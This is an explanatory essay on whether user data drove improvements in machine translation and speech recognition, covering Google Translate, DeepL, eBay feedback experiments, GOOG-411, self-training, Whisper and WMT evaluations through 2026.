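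According to Google's *Translate Community* (2015), more than a million people had made 50 million contributions by December 2015. Google said they had helped it launch ten languages, including Chichewa and Malayalam, and that the community had supplied translations for "almost 50%" of the most common phrases. Google (2016) reported totals of 3.5 million people and 90 million contributions by April 2016.

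The figure for common phrases is the best evidence that translation ever had a working flywheel, but Google did not say how many phrases it counted as most common or how much better the new translations were. The amount of text was also small. In a ten-day challenge in 2015, volunteers translated or checked nearly 2.5 million phrases totaling about 12 million words, or roughly five words per phrase. At that length, all 90 million contributions would total about 430 million words across more than 100 languages. Uszkoreit and colleagues had mined more than ten times as many words in French alone.

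It is also doubtful that this counts as deployment data. Volunteers contributed at organised events, such as the challenge tied to Google's developer conference and a "Translatathon" in India. Their work resembles commissioned data that Google got for free, and the supply depended more on recruiting volunteers than on how many people used the service. Even if every contributor was also a user, contributors made up only 0.7% of the 500 million people using the service in 2016. Volunteers may have provided a substantial share of the improvement for a language such as Chichewa, but there is no documented date of ignition for translation as a whole.

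### Linguee and DeepL

DeepL, a German translation service launched in 2017, came from Linguee, a search service that opened in 2009 and showed people how human translators had handled a word or phrase in real sentences. Linguee's eight years of search logs could in principle show which examples people found useful, which makes DeepL look at first like a product of usage data.

The published accounts instead credit the sentences used for training. Harvard's *DeepL* gives the company's figure of one billion translations, all bilingual sentences that Linguee's crawler had collected from the internet. Many of the texts came from multilateral institutions, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI-based translation software*. Paid work may have mattered too. sulfonilklorida's anonymous blog post *DeepL* says that in-house specialists and hundreds of freelance linguists judged the quality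 of Linguee's sentence pairs.

On the available evidence, DeepL started with public data that its founders had spent years collecting and cleaning. A rival could have built the same collection without running a search service. DeepL may also have used Linguee's search logs. Slator, a translation industry news site, reported that DeepL's chief technology officer said very little about the model at launch, so this can't be ruled out.

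### What eBay learned from its shoppers

The clearest measurement of how user feedback affects translation comes from eBay, which translates product titles so that people can buy from sellers abroad. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tested two kinds of feedback on titles translated from English into Spanish. They started with a neural network trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from public sources, such as parliamentary proceedings and film subtitles, but not on any product titles. It scored 28.38 BLEU on eBay's titles.

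Star ratings were the first kind. Shoppers could hover over a translated title, see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. The researchers had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. They asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the same translations, and found no correlation between the experts' average scores and the shoppers'. One translated title for bean seeds averaged 1.0 from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. The researchers couldn't tell whether shoppers were rating the translation, the picture, the product or how the purchase had gone. The experts also agreed poorly with each other, so judging a title out of context is probably hard for anyone.

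Training on the star ratings didn't measurably help. One method scored 28.19 BLEU, slightly below the starting model, and scored the same when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random. Training only on five-star translations reached 34.35, compared with 34.16 for a random selection of the same size and 34.47 for all the translations regardless of rating. The improvement came from training on the existing eBay system's translations of product titles.

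The other kind of feedback came from searches. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers assumed a good translation of it would use the words in the query. One shopper, for example, searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), and eBay correctly translated "candado" as "lock". But it translated "lock" in a product title back into Spanish as "cerradura", a different word for a lock, when the shopper would have preferred "candado", the word in the query.

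The researchers rewarded the model for each word that matched the query, and combined this with ordinary training so that it wouldn't learn to just repeat the query. After removing unsuitable examples, they had about 164,000 left, or 15% of the collection.

| Model | BLEU | Edits needed per 100 words | Match with shoppers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| Trained on eBay's old translations, no feedback | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
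| Trained on the same translations with the search signal | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |

The search signal was useful, but it accounts for only 2% of the improvement in BLEU, 10% of the reduction in edits and 22% of the improvement in matching queries. The last figure is the least surprising, because the training directly rewarded matching words. On that measure the new model did beat eBay's old system, which scored 65.33, so it learned something from the feedback that it could not have learned by copying the old system.

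This also completed the feedback loop only once. Kreutzer and colleagues trained the model offline on stored logs, and regular updates from users' behaviour were still only planned.

### Machine translations return as training data

Heavy use of machine translation could also make the training data worse. Website owners publish machine translations, crawlers collect them as if people had written them, and the next system learns the previous system's errors. Google (2012) reported that more than a million websites had added its translation plug-in by May 2012.

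Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, mined parallel text and checked the pages' code for translation plug-ins to estimate how much of the text was machine-translated. In the three worst cases among pages paired with English, plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the mined text in Tagalog, 44.5% in Hindi and 41.9% in Galician. The check would have missed any machine translation that someone had pasted into a page by hand.

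Their remedy was a watermark that would let Google recognise its own translations. A translation system usually has several versions of a sentence that are about equally good. The researchers used a secret function to turn each version into a string of ones and zeros that looks random. Whenever the loss in quality was small, the system chose a version with more ones. The excess is too small to detect in a single sentence, but it can be detected over a whole document. If a text without the watermark yields 1,000 digits, about 500 should be ones, and fewer than one such text in a thousand would have 550 or more.

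To make the watermark survive editing, the researchers could apply the function to sequences of three to five words, so that changing one word affected only the sequences containing it. When watermarking lowered the French BLEU score by 0.2 points, the system recognised 85% of its own output using whole sentences and 77% using short sequences. It wrongly flagged no more than 8% of unmarked text in any of the four languages tested.

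Venugopal and colleagues reported experiments with the watermark, not its use in a live service. Google's watermark also couldn't have identified translations from Microsoft or anyone else, or those already online. The problem still existed in 2024, when Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues reported in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* that text appearing online in many languages at once was so poor that machines had probably translated it. In languages with little data, this material made up most of the translated text and a large fraction of all text on the web. Much of it seemed to have started as poor English content. The loop therefore does the most harm in languages that have the least human translation to dilute the errors.

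### Google changes the method in 2016

The biggest documented improvement of the period came from a new design. Google's statistical system broke a sentence into words and phrases and translated the pieces. In 2016 Google introduced a neural network that first converts the whole sentence into lists of numbers, then produces the translation one piece of a word at a time. At each step, a component called attention gives more weight to the relevant parts of the original. Researchers had already built similar networks, but these were slow, translated rare words poorly and sometimes skipped part of a sentence. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, solved enough of these problems to put such a network into production.

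Google asked people fluent in both languages to score translations from 0 to 6, using 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each language pair. From English into Spanish, the old system averaged 4.885, the neural system 5.428 and human translators 5.504. The neural system had closed 87% of the gap between the old system and the human score. Across six language directions, it closed 58% to 87% of the gap, which Google described as a reduction in translation errors of about 60%. The sentences were short and isolated, so the results don't show how the system handled long or difficult documents.

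Google's internal training collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones, and they may have included some volunteers' translations. But Wu and colleagues also trained the network on a public collection of 36 million English and French sentence pairs. In that comparison, the best earlier phrase-based system scored 3.87, a combination of eight neural networks scored 4.46 and human translators scored 4.82. The neural networks closed 62% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators without any data from Google's users.

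In the model of loop strength, this is a fall in k, the level of error for a given amount of data. With the translation exponent measured at Baidu, cutting the error by 60% through data alone would have taken about 1,300 times as much data. The comparison is rough because Baidu counted wrong word pieces, while Google used people's scores. Still, it suggests why deep learning "reset the translation game", as Lehman put it.

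Wu and colleagues also found that a higher BLEU score may not mean a noticeable improvement. Further training aimed directly at BLEU raised the combined French system's score from 40.35 to 41.16. But people rated its translations 4.44, compared with 4.46 without the extra training, so the researchers left this step out of their tests on Google's own data. eBay's gain from its search signal was much smaller, at 0.13 points, though on a different test.

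Translation is an awkward case for the ignition rule. The rule counts from the date when user data starts to drive progress, and translation had no such date by 2016, when Google removed more than half of the remaining gap to human translators in several major languages. Google kept investing in public text afterwards. VentureBeat's *How Google is using emerging AI techniques to improve language translation quality* reported that in 2020 Google upgraded the crawler that collects example translations. In March 2024 Google (2024) announced that it had turned off Contribute, the feature for suggesting a better translation, because its systems had improved so much. According to Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute*, users can still rate a translation "good" or "poor", but these ratings are similar to the feedback that Kreutzer and colleagues had found no better than noise.

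## 2007–2019: speech recognition learns from live voice traffic

Unlike most readers of a translation, people who talk to a speech recogniser can tell when it is wrong, because they know what they said. If it mishears them, they repeat themselves, hang up or start typing, and the company can log that reaction along with the recording. Speech companies also had more reason than translation companies to want users' data. *Google's research chief* (2011), a New Scientist article about Google's research director Peter Norvig, points out that the web held far less speech than text or images. OpenAI's Whisper, which learned from transcribed audio on the web, came out 11 years later.

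### A phone line that collected voices

In April 2007 Google opened a public test of GOOG-411, a free telephone directory for the United States. Callers said a city and state, then the name of a business or a category such as "hardware stores". The software searched Google Maps, read out up to eight results and offered to connect the call. Google's engineers provided no human operators for difficult requests because callers behave differently when an operator is available, and because the engineers expected the software to improve with data.

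In an October 2007 interview quoted by Google Operating System (2007), an unofficial blog about the company, Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice president, doubted that free directory enquiries would make money and said Google ran the line because "we need to build a great speech-to-text model". Google also wanted to use the model for other things, such as searching the speech in videos. Google logged every call, and Mike Cohen, who founded its speech group, later told Xconomy that the logged calls were valuable training data, but that the main reason for the line was to offer local search by phone.

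The calls were good training material because the names of American towns and businesses cover most of the sounds of English. They also provided a rough check on accuracy, since the system had probably understood a caller who let it dial the business.

### What the calls improved

A recogniser of that period had two main parts, which learned from different data. The acoustic model estimated how well the recorded sounds fit each possible word, and the language model estimated how likely each word was after the words before it. Suppose someone says "new york pizza" on a noisy street, and the acoustic model scores the last word 0.4 for "pieces" and 0.3 for "pizza" (all numbers here are invented). After "new york", the language model gives "pizza" a probability of 0.02 and "pieces" 0.0001. Multiplying the two numbers for each word gives 0.006 for "pizza" and 0.00004 for "pieces", so the recogniser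 chooses "pizza".

*Deploying GOOG-411*, by Bacchiani, Beaufays and colleagues, describes how Google retrained both parts. Google saved and transcribed the calls, tested the system on the newest ones, and trained it on all the older ones before updating the live service. Between February and September 2007, the share of business requests that the system correctly understood and accepted rose by about 25 percentage points, with the system set to accept a wrong interpretation 10% of the time.

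More data explains only part of that rise. When the researchers trained the acoustic model on 64 times as many calls, up to thousands of hours, it gained 8 points. Extra calls did more for the language model, which gained about 3 points with every doubling. But calls were not its best source of data:

| Training data for the language model | Requests correctly accepted, compared with typed searches |
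|---|---|
| Databases of businesses and places | 33 points lower |
| Transcribed GOOG-411 calls | 6 points lower |
| Typed Google Maps searches | – |
| All three together | 5 points higher |

The databases did badly because they list official names, such as "starbucks coffee", while callers just say "starbucks". People typing into Google Maps had already learned to use the short names, and Google had orders of magnitude more typed searches than transcribed calls. But typed searches differed somewhat from calls. For example, "real estate" was common on the website and rare on the phone. Bacchiani and colleagues estimated that quadrupling the number of transcribed calls would have been as useful as all the typed searches.

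Typed searches became more important as training data when Google launched Voice Search on the iPhone in November 2008, because users could ask about anything. Google trained its language model on anonymised queries typed into google.com (Chelba, 2012, *Large Scale Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition*). By July 2011 it had trained the model on more than 230 billion words, with a vocabulary of a million, according to Google Research's *Google Americas Faculty Summit Day 1*. *Language Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition Meets the Web* (Schalkwyk, Harb and colleagues, 2012) found that a vocabulary of that size missed fewer than 1% of the words in new queries. The typed queries contained 88% of the four-word sequences in new queries, and using them cut recognition errors by up to 10%. Adding progressively older queries helped less and could hurt slightly, because people's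 searches change.

These queries were deployment data from a different product, web search. Google's speech recogniser therefore benefited from the search flywheel from the start. A rival without a search engine could not have copied this advantage, even with equally good speech engineers.

### Ignition within months

The best date for ignition in speech is 2007, GOOG-411's first year. The acoustic models that Bacchiani and colleagues compared were trained entirely on speech from callers to the service. The lag was about five months from the public test to their last measurement, or a year if we count from September 2006, when their chart of incoming calls begins. Google's web search took seven to nine years, but GOOG-411's engineers built retraining into the service from the start.

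Google also published its evidence quickly, whereas much of the evidence for web search came out only in court. It presented the GOOG-411 results at a conference in 2008, so a forecaster could have identified this ignition about a year after it happened, and eight years before Microsoft announced human parity on recorded telephone conversations.

But the 2007 date is for a service that did a narrow task in one country. Voice Search started with models trained on GOOG-411 calls, and at first it worked best with American accents because, Google explained, GOOG-411 had launched widely only in the United States. When Voice Search came out, Jim Glass, a speech researcher at MIT, predicted in MIT Technology Review (2008) that the speech it collected would improve the recogniser. Cohen confirmed in January 2011 that training on Voice Search's own recordings had improved it. Ignition for open-ended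 speech therefore came at most 26 months after Voice Search launched.

The evidence is weaker for the last link of the loop, that better recognition led to more use. GOOG-411's traffic rose when Google advertised it and again at its official launch, so the chart can't show whether accuracy attracted callers. Spoken queries to Google more than doubled in the year to July 2011, which Google Research took as a sign that the answers were fast and accurate enough. But Android phones were spreading rapidly at the same time, which would have increased spoken queries even if the recogniser hadn't improved.

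### Training without transcribers

GOOG-411's loop still depended on transcripts of the calls. A company can't afford to have people transcribe everything that millions of users say, so if training requires transcripts, most of the recordings go unused. Google Research reported in 2011 that its approach based on transcribed speech did not improve as more audio came in. The team switched to continuously adding users' spoken queries to its training data without transcribing them.

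The basic method is called self-training, and it is older than Google's speech group. Kemp and Waibel, in *Unsupervised Training of a Speech Recognizer*, started with 30 minutes of transcribed speech, used the resulting recogniser to transcribe 50 more hours, and screened out likely errors. Kapralova, Alex and colleagues (2014), in *A big data approach to acoustic model training corpus selection*, described a much larger version at Google:

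1. The live recogniser transcribes what users say, and Google logs the recordings.
2. A slower and more accurate recogniser transcribes the recordings again. It would keep a user waiting too long, but it can work through the logs overnight.
3. A filter keeps recordings with high confidence scores and suitable lengths, and limits how often the same phrase appears.
4. Google trains a new acoustic model on what remains.

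For each language, the researchers started with about three decades of recorded speech and kept up to 15,000 hours, or around 6%. Nobody transcribed any of it by hand. The new models performed 10% better in relative terms for Brazilian Portuguese, French, Italian and Russian.

A recogniser can learn from its own output because its language model corrects some of its acoustic model's mistakes, as Strope, Beeferman and colleagues explained in *Unsupervised Testing Strategies for ASR*. In the pizza example, the acoustic model on its own preferred "pieces", and the language model corrected it. The stored label is "pizza", so the next acoustic model learns what "pizza" sounds like with traffic in the background. If the language model misses a mistake, the wrong word becomes the training label. In practice, Google compared the results of a strong language model, which knew about sequences of words,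 with those of a weak one, which knew only how common each word was. It then adjusted the acoustic model so that the results with the weak language model came closer to those with the strong one.

By 2011 Google was training acoustic models of different sizes on 11 million recordings, most of them untranscribed. The most accurate model got 13.9% of words wrong on Voice Search. The smallest, which had a tenth as many components and was trained on the same data, got 16.0% wrong.

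### When the recogniser learns its own mistakes

Self-training cannot correct an error that both parts of the recogniser make with high confidence. If the recogniser always transcribes a new singer's name as a similar common phrase, each search for the singer adds another wrong label, and the next model makes the mistake with higher confidence. Strope and colleagues were "concerned about converging away from reality". They counted what users did after seeing the recogniser's results, as a check from outside the loop.

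Human transcripts were a poor check, partly because Google showed transcribers the live system's guess to save typing, and they sometimes accepted a wrong one by pressing return. Scoring against these transcripts credited the live system for its mistakes and penalised a better model for correcting them. In some early experiments, this bias made error rates seem to rise after changes that should have helped.

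To measure the transcribers' accuracy, Strope and colleagues then had 200,000 Voice Search recordings transcribed twice. The transcribers started from deliberately worse guesses so that the best systems would not have an advantage. The two transcripts agreed only half the time, even ignoring trivial differences. If the transcribers' errors were independent, each was right about 71% of the time, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The researchers believed their software was already more than 70% accurate. Many of the transcribers' errors involved local businesses or popular names they had never heard of.

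Filtering by confidence also favours easy recordings. A recogniser usually gives high scores to common queries and clear voices, which appear often in its training data, and low scores to the unusual ones from which it could learn most. If each model's scores determine the next model's training data, that data can gradually fill up with common queries. *Training Data Selection Based On Context-Dependent State Matching* (Siohan, 2014) addressed this by selecting recordings that together contained speech sounds in the same proportions as a reference collection.

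Using a stronger teacher (the model that supplies the labels) limits both problems. A stronger teacher gets more of the labels right, and it can be confident about recordings that are hard for the live recogniser. Google researchers later trained the same Voice Search model once on human labels and once on a strong teacher's labels. The model got 5.9% of words wrong with the human labels and 5.1% with the teacher's.

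### Deep networks and the stored recordings

The acoustic models of 2007 to 2011 represented each speech sound with a mixture of bell curves (Gaussians) and made poor use of additional data. GOOG-411's researchers put the accuracy of comparable commercial systems at between 50% and 80% of requests. If GOOG-411 was in that range, its gain of 8 points from 64 times the data implies an exponent b of only 0.04 to 0.08 in the learning curve E = k·D^(−b), compared with 0.299 for Baidu's deep networks in speech. At GOOG-411's implied exponents, 64 times as much data removes between 14% and 29% of the errors, compared with about 71% at Baidu's.

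That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Baidu counted wrong characters instead of wrong requests, and it enlarged its networks as the data grew, while Google kept its acoustic model's design fixed. Bacchiani and colleagues also suspected that their gains were small because their training and test calls were so alike, sometimes coming from the same person.

Navdeep Jaitly, a student of the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, brought deep networks to Google's speech team as an intern. Three months of work cut Voice Search's error rate by 10%. In results Google published in 2012, a deep network trained on 5,870 hours of Voice Search recordings got 12.3% of words wrong, compared with 16.0% for the best older model, which had learned from far more speech. Google also trained the older kind of model on 87,000 hours of filtered recordings, which reduced errors by 6% to 11%, depending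 on how good the starting system was.

So at first, deep networks reduced the amount of speech a company needed. A rival with a deep network and 5,870 hours of speech could have beaten Google's older system, much as a neural translator trained on public text could overtake a phrase-based one. Google's stored recordings still gave it an advantage, because it could immediately train deep networks on real queries. Two years later, Kapralova and colleagues were selecting up to 15,000 hours of recordings in each of several languages.

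### Amazon's million hours

In 2019 Amazon tested how far this could go with recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa. In *Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech*, Parthasarathi and Strom used 7,000 hours of speech labelled by people and a million hours of unlabelled speech. They drew the unlabelled speech at random from live traffic and did not filter it by confidence.

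They first trained a large teacher network on the labelled speech. The teacher processed each recording both forwards and backwards, which a live assistant can't do because it has to respond before it has the whole recording. For each instant of sound, the teacher gave probabilities for 3,183 possible speech units, and the researchers stored the top 20. A smaller student network, fast enough for live use, then learned to reproduce those probabilities. If the teacher gave "p" a probability of 60% and "b" 40%, the student learned that the sound was ambiguous, so an uncertain recording did less damage than a single wrong label would have. The student also trained on the labelled speech at intervals.

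On a validation set, the first stage of training gave these results:

| Unlabelled speech | Training setup | Reduction in word errors, compared with labelled speech alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 16 processors | 10.8% |
| 100,000 hours | 64 processors, faster but less accurate | 7.8% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 64 processors, faster but less accurate | 13.7% |

The two 64-processor runs give the fairest comparison. The first 100,000 hours removed 7.8% of the original errors, and the next 900,000 removed another 5.9%. An average hour from the second batch therefore removed about a twelfth as many errors as one from the first. In the model of loop strength, these results correspond to an exponent of about 0.03, so the loop would run away only if a were above 30.

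The experiment probably understates what a million hours of speech could do. The student was fixed at 24 million parameters, and a network of fixed size eventually stops improving with more data. Its teacher was trained on only 7,000 hours. But Amazon needed a fast network for live use, and most companies would have faced the same limit.

For the model trained on only the 7,000 labelled hours, adding a final stage of training that scored it on whole recordings instead of separate instants cut errors by 10.7%. That almost exactly matched the best result from adding 100,000 unlabelled hours. The gains from better training and more speech partly added up. When both models went through that final stage, the million-hour model made 11.6% fewer errors than the one trained only on labelled speech.

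The extra recordings helped most where recognition was hardest. The million-hour model made 6.7% fewer errors in the quietest recordings and over 13% fewer in the noisiest. In a test with speakers placed around a real room, errors fell by 9.8% in the easiest position and by between 16.5% and 22.2% in the others. Non-native speakers gained slightly more than native ones. An average across all users can therefore understate how much a late-stage flywheel helps the people the product still serves badly.

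### Permission to keep and review recordings

Companies could use these recordings only while users and regulators allowed it. In 2014, Android users who enabled the "OK Google" voice command on every screen also enabled a setting called Audio History. Google Operating System's *Google Audio History* (2014) reported that Google could then store each spoken request, plus a few seconds of audio from before it, to improve its speech recognition. The notice did not make it obvious that a person might listen to the recordings.

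In 2019 journalists revealed that workers for Amazon, Google and Apple were listening to samples of recordings from the companies' voice assistants, including private conversations recorded by accident. That summer Apple suspended its review programme worldwide, Google paused its own in the European Union after a German regulator intervened, and Amazon let customers opt out of human review. Apple restarted its programme in the autumn, only with users who had agreed to take part.

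These changes affected human review, and software could still label recordings, as it did in Google's and Amazon's systems. But Amazon's million-hour model depended on 7,000 hours of speech that people had labelled, both to train its teacher model and for the final stage of its own training. If people can review only volunteers' recordings, new human-labelled data will come from a smaller group who may not talk like everyone else. Amazon's results suggest that losing recordings from difficult conditions would do the most harm.

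## 2016–2023: models trained on public text and audio overtake usage data

Google had working flywheels in search and speech, but in both fields, starting with search, a method that learned from public data later did much of the same work without users. In his December 2016 talk, Lehman told colleagues that Google faked its understanding of documents, and suggested that a computer might someday judge a page from its words alone. He later told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that this suggestion had seemed "a little bit of a crazy idea" and that he had felt anxious about presenting it.

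Even then, Lehman expected the computer to need Google's logs, but "it turned out not to be the case," he testified in September 2023. He had reasoned that language has meaning because it means something to people, so a machine would have to see how people react to text before it could understand any. If he had been right, a company with billions of logged reactions would have had an advantage that public text could never replace.

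### BERT beats a decade of work

A model trained on public text first overtook older systems in WebAnswers, the part of Google that picks a short passage to answer a query and shows it above the links. Just before Christmas 2018, Google found that BERT, a neural network built by its own researchers, beat all the earlier WebAnswers systems combined by a large margin. Dozens of engineers had worked on those systems for about a decade.

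Google first trained BERT on plain text, where it learned the general structure of language, and then fine-tuned it by training it a little further on examples of one task. The examples were queries paired with passages that paid raters had marked as good, bad or somewhere in between. Google had spent years building a large bank of them. BERT's win therefore depended on commissioned data as well as public data. Lehman wasn't sure whether the WebAnswers team used any user data.

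Clicks had never been much help in WebAnswers. If a passage answers the question, the user reads it and leaves, so a click is, if anything, a weak sign that the answer failed. One colleague told Lehman that a click was worth about a tenth as much there as in the ranking of ordinary results, though another thought it was worth more than that. BERT's first success was therefore in a part of search where the flywheel was weak, which makes it poor evidence about the ranked list of links, where clicks worked best. Google's second use of BERT, a system called DeepRank, was in that list.

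### What a hidden word teaches

Guessing missing words can help a network learn which pages answer a query. The training program takes a sentence, such as "The tap dripped until I replaced the worn washer", and hides a word, in this case "washer". The network then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. Before training, it might give "washer" one chance in 30,000, the same as "piano". The program adjusts the network's parameters to make "washer" slightly more likely in that gap, then moves on to the next gap.

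Grammar helps the network at first by limiting the word to nouns, but to rule out "piano" the network has to learn that taps contain washers and that worn washers cause drips. "Tap" and "faucet" also appear among the same neighbouring words, so the network learns to represent them in nearly the same way. It can then match the query "tap drips" to a page about replacing a faucet washer, even if the query and the page share no words and nobody has searched for that before.

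Click logs contain the same relation only indirectly, through people rephrasing their searches, and each search yields just a few comparisons between pages. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, about 15% of the text, so a 1,000-word page supplies about 150 words to predict, and any company can download the page.

Other models predict the next word instead of a hidden one, and they learn in much the same way. Lehman gave the court the example of a model trained on school worksheets. Being able to add helps a model predict what follows "4 plus 7 is", and such models learned to solve sums not in their training text. He found it startling that a search for patterns in language could produce something like the reasoning of the people who wrote the text.

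### Lehman's warning to the heads of search

On 26 December 2018 Lehman emailed Google's search leaders to predict that a deep learning system would soon clearly outperform the relevance algorithms Google had accumulated over 20 years. The Justice Department later published the email and some of the replies as *Thought for the holidays* (Grushetsky, Gray and Lehman, 2023). Lehman used "relevance" to mean only whether a page and a query are about the same thing, which he considered the main task in ranking. He thought deep learning would almost certainly outperform the existing algorithms within five years, and possibly within six months. One colleague replied that six months was much closer.

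Lehman worried that somebody else would build the system. He listed Microsoft, Baidu, Yandex, Amazon, Apple "or even a startup", and pointed to translation, where deep learning had wiped out much of the advantage of earlier work. Google had invested heavily in the new method and did well, but a small startup still beat its neural translator on benchmarks. Lehman didn't name the startup, but DeepL, which had launched the year before with sentence pairs collected from the web, fits the description.

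The same could happen in search. Lehman concluded from BERT that huge amounts of user feedback could be "largely replaced by unsupervised learning from raw text". He did see reasons for delay, since Google's memorisation systems were much larger than any neural network of the time and held a great deal of knowledge that seemed crucial. He opposed staking everything on deep learning straight away because he expected a full takeover to be at least a couple of years off, and Google would lose improvements from the older methods in the meantime. Someone replying in the thread gave other reasons engineers preferred their handmade systems, such as being able to make a narrow change and predict its effect.

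### MUM learns without clicks

Google's next big language model for search, MUM, was nearly ready for use in 2021. Google trained it on large volumes of internet text and used none of its own click or query data. MUM did about a thousand times as much computation as BERT for each piece of text, and Lehman said this should let it understand language more deeply.

Public tests from those years show how fast the models improved. BERT scored above people on GLUE, a set of language tasks, so the researchers behind GLUE designed a harder set, SuperGLUE, on which BERT scored only about 60. They expected SuperGLUE to stay difficult for much longer, but about a year later T5, the Google network from which MUM was developed, reached roughly human level on it.

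MUM also needed less commissioned data. Google had to fine-tune BERT on a collection of rated examples for each task, but with MUM, two or three examples in the input were often enough. A rival with a model like MUM would have needed fewer clicks and raters.

Lehman gave this evidence under questioning by Google's lawyer, and it supported Google's argument that its users' data was less of an advantage than the government claimed. But he had written the email almost two years before the government sued. In court he said that his prediction had largely come true, because OpenAI and almost every major American technology company now had such systems, and people could download them and run them on a large PC.

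### Whisper and the web's transcribed audio

Speech companies had seemed safer because for years the web held much less speech than text. But by 2022 it held enough for OpenAI, which had no voice assistant, to train its Whisper model on 680,000 hours of audio that people had put online with transcripts. This was still less than the million hours Amazon had drawn from Alexa.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, which learned to predict a transcript from the sound, one piece of a word at a time. Many transcripts on the web had come from other speech recognisers, so the researchers removed those that showed signs of this, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. Otherwise Whisper would have learned to copy the older systems' mistakes. Google's translation researchers had faced the same problem with machine-translated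 web pages.

The researchers compared Whisper with four commercial transcription services on seven collections of long recordings, including talks, earnings calls and interviews. Whisper made fewer errors than the services on most of them. The comparison may have slightly disadvantaged Whisper, because the companies could have trained their systems on some of these public recordings. On 25 recordings from one of the collections, professional human transcribers were only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper.

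These tests did not include commands to a voice assistant, so they don't show that Whisper would have beaten Amazon's recogniser on requests to Alexa. Whisper's task was also easier in one respect, because it could process up to 30 seconds of a recording before producing any text, while an assistant has to answer immediately.

More web audio eventually stopped helping much, just as more Alexa audio had. A medium-sized model trained on 54,000 hours had an average error rate of 10.9% in English, compared with 9.9% when trained on the full 680,000 hours. That is an exponent of about 0.04, close to the 0.03 implied by Amazon's results. A newcomer could therefore have got most of the benefit in English with less than a tenth of the audio, and could have obtained that much without users' recordings.

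Whisper became a standard tool. The organisers of the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used a later version to transcribe YouTube clips for their translation contest (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Its transcripts still sometimes contained invented text, and the Japanese ones had almost no punctuation. The clips were the hardest material in the contest, probably because of transcription errors. From English into Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 out of 100 on speech and 96.8 on fiction, although the organisers had selected the clips, but not the stories, for difficulty.

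Transcription was still imperfect in 2026. When the AI company Cohere evaluated its translation model on that year's WMT test, it gave the AI judge transcripts that people had cleaned up (*North Small Translate*, 2026). Companies were also competing on harder transcription tasks than Whisper's. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse Voice Transcribe, trained on more than 70 languages for live captions, voice agents and recordings with several speakers (Stasimioti, *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription*, 2026).

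### General language models take over translation

Translation had no data flywheel, but general language models did overtake the specialised systems that companies had built from parallel text and run for hundreds of millions of users. The 2025 WMT contest gives the best evidence because people, mostly professional translators or trained annotators, scored the results. The organisers entered three popular online translation services under code names, along with 20 language models not adapted for the contest.

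Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, and in 10 of those it matched or beat the human translation. Human translators finished in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that included them. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the human translations had not gone through the checks that a published book or a sworn document would get, and that annotators may have their own style preferences.

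The average human scores for three of the pairs show how much the results varied:

| Translation | English to Estonian | English to Chinese | English to Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 83.1 | 82.1 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 83.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 84.0 | 77.0 |
| Claude 4 | 53.0 | 86.9 | 55.7 |
| Online service "B" | 60.2 | not scored by people | 1.7 |

The online service probably did so badly in Arabic because it wrote the standard language instead of the Egyptian dialect. In Chinese, the organisers left it out of the human scoring because its automatic scores were too low. Dranch (2025), one of the contest's organisers, wrote in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task. That is an exaggeration, since service "B" beat Claude 4 in Estonian by seven points.

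Not all the winners were large. Algharb, which came first in Chinese with a score of 88.4, is a fine-tuned version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, a freely available Chinese model. A team with no translation customers could have started from the same model.

The gap was still there in 2026. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on its own translation models, the Chinese company Tencent ran many systems on 20 language pairs from that year's WMT test and had two AI judges score them out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.2. The four commercial translation services scored lower: Qwen-MT-Flash got 77.8, Microsoft 66.5, iFlytek 60.3 and Volcano 51.5.

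AI judges deserve some suspicion. In 2025 one system ranked first in automatic evaluation for all but one language pair but did considerably worse in human evaluation, apparently because its developers had used similar automatic judges to train it. In Tencent's comparison, the judges came from DeepSeek and Qwen, and so did the two models with the highest scores. But a separate judge from OpenAI also ranked those two models highest. It scored GPT-6.1 Sol about 15 points above Microsoft's service, though less than two points above Qwen-MT-Flash. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Microsoft's.

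Corrections from people who know both languages may still be useful. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 entries with another automatic judge. Machine translations that a person had post-edited had the best average rank, 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.5. The judge might prefer polished text, but if the ranking is right, post-editing still produced better translations than the best models did on their own. Google had hoped to collect this kind of correction with Translator Toolkit.

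### What clicks are still good for

When the judge asked Lehman in 2023 to look five or ten years ahead, he guessed that search engines would rely mostly on deep learning and that user data would have a "much diminished" role. He used toothpaste as an example of where user data would still help. A language model can tell that a hundred pages are about toothpaste, but it may not be able to tell from the text which brand people actually want. Clicks can show this, and Lehman thought that it would take far less data than Google had needed to teach its systems what pages were about.

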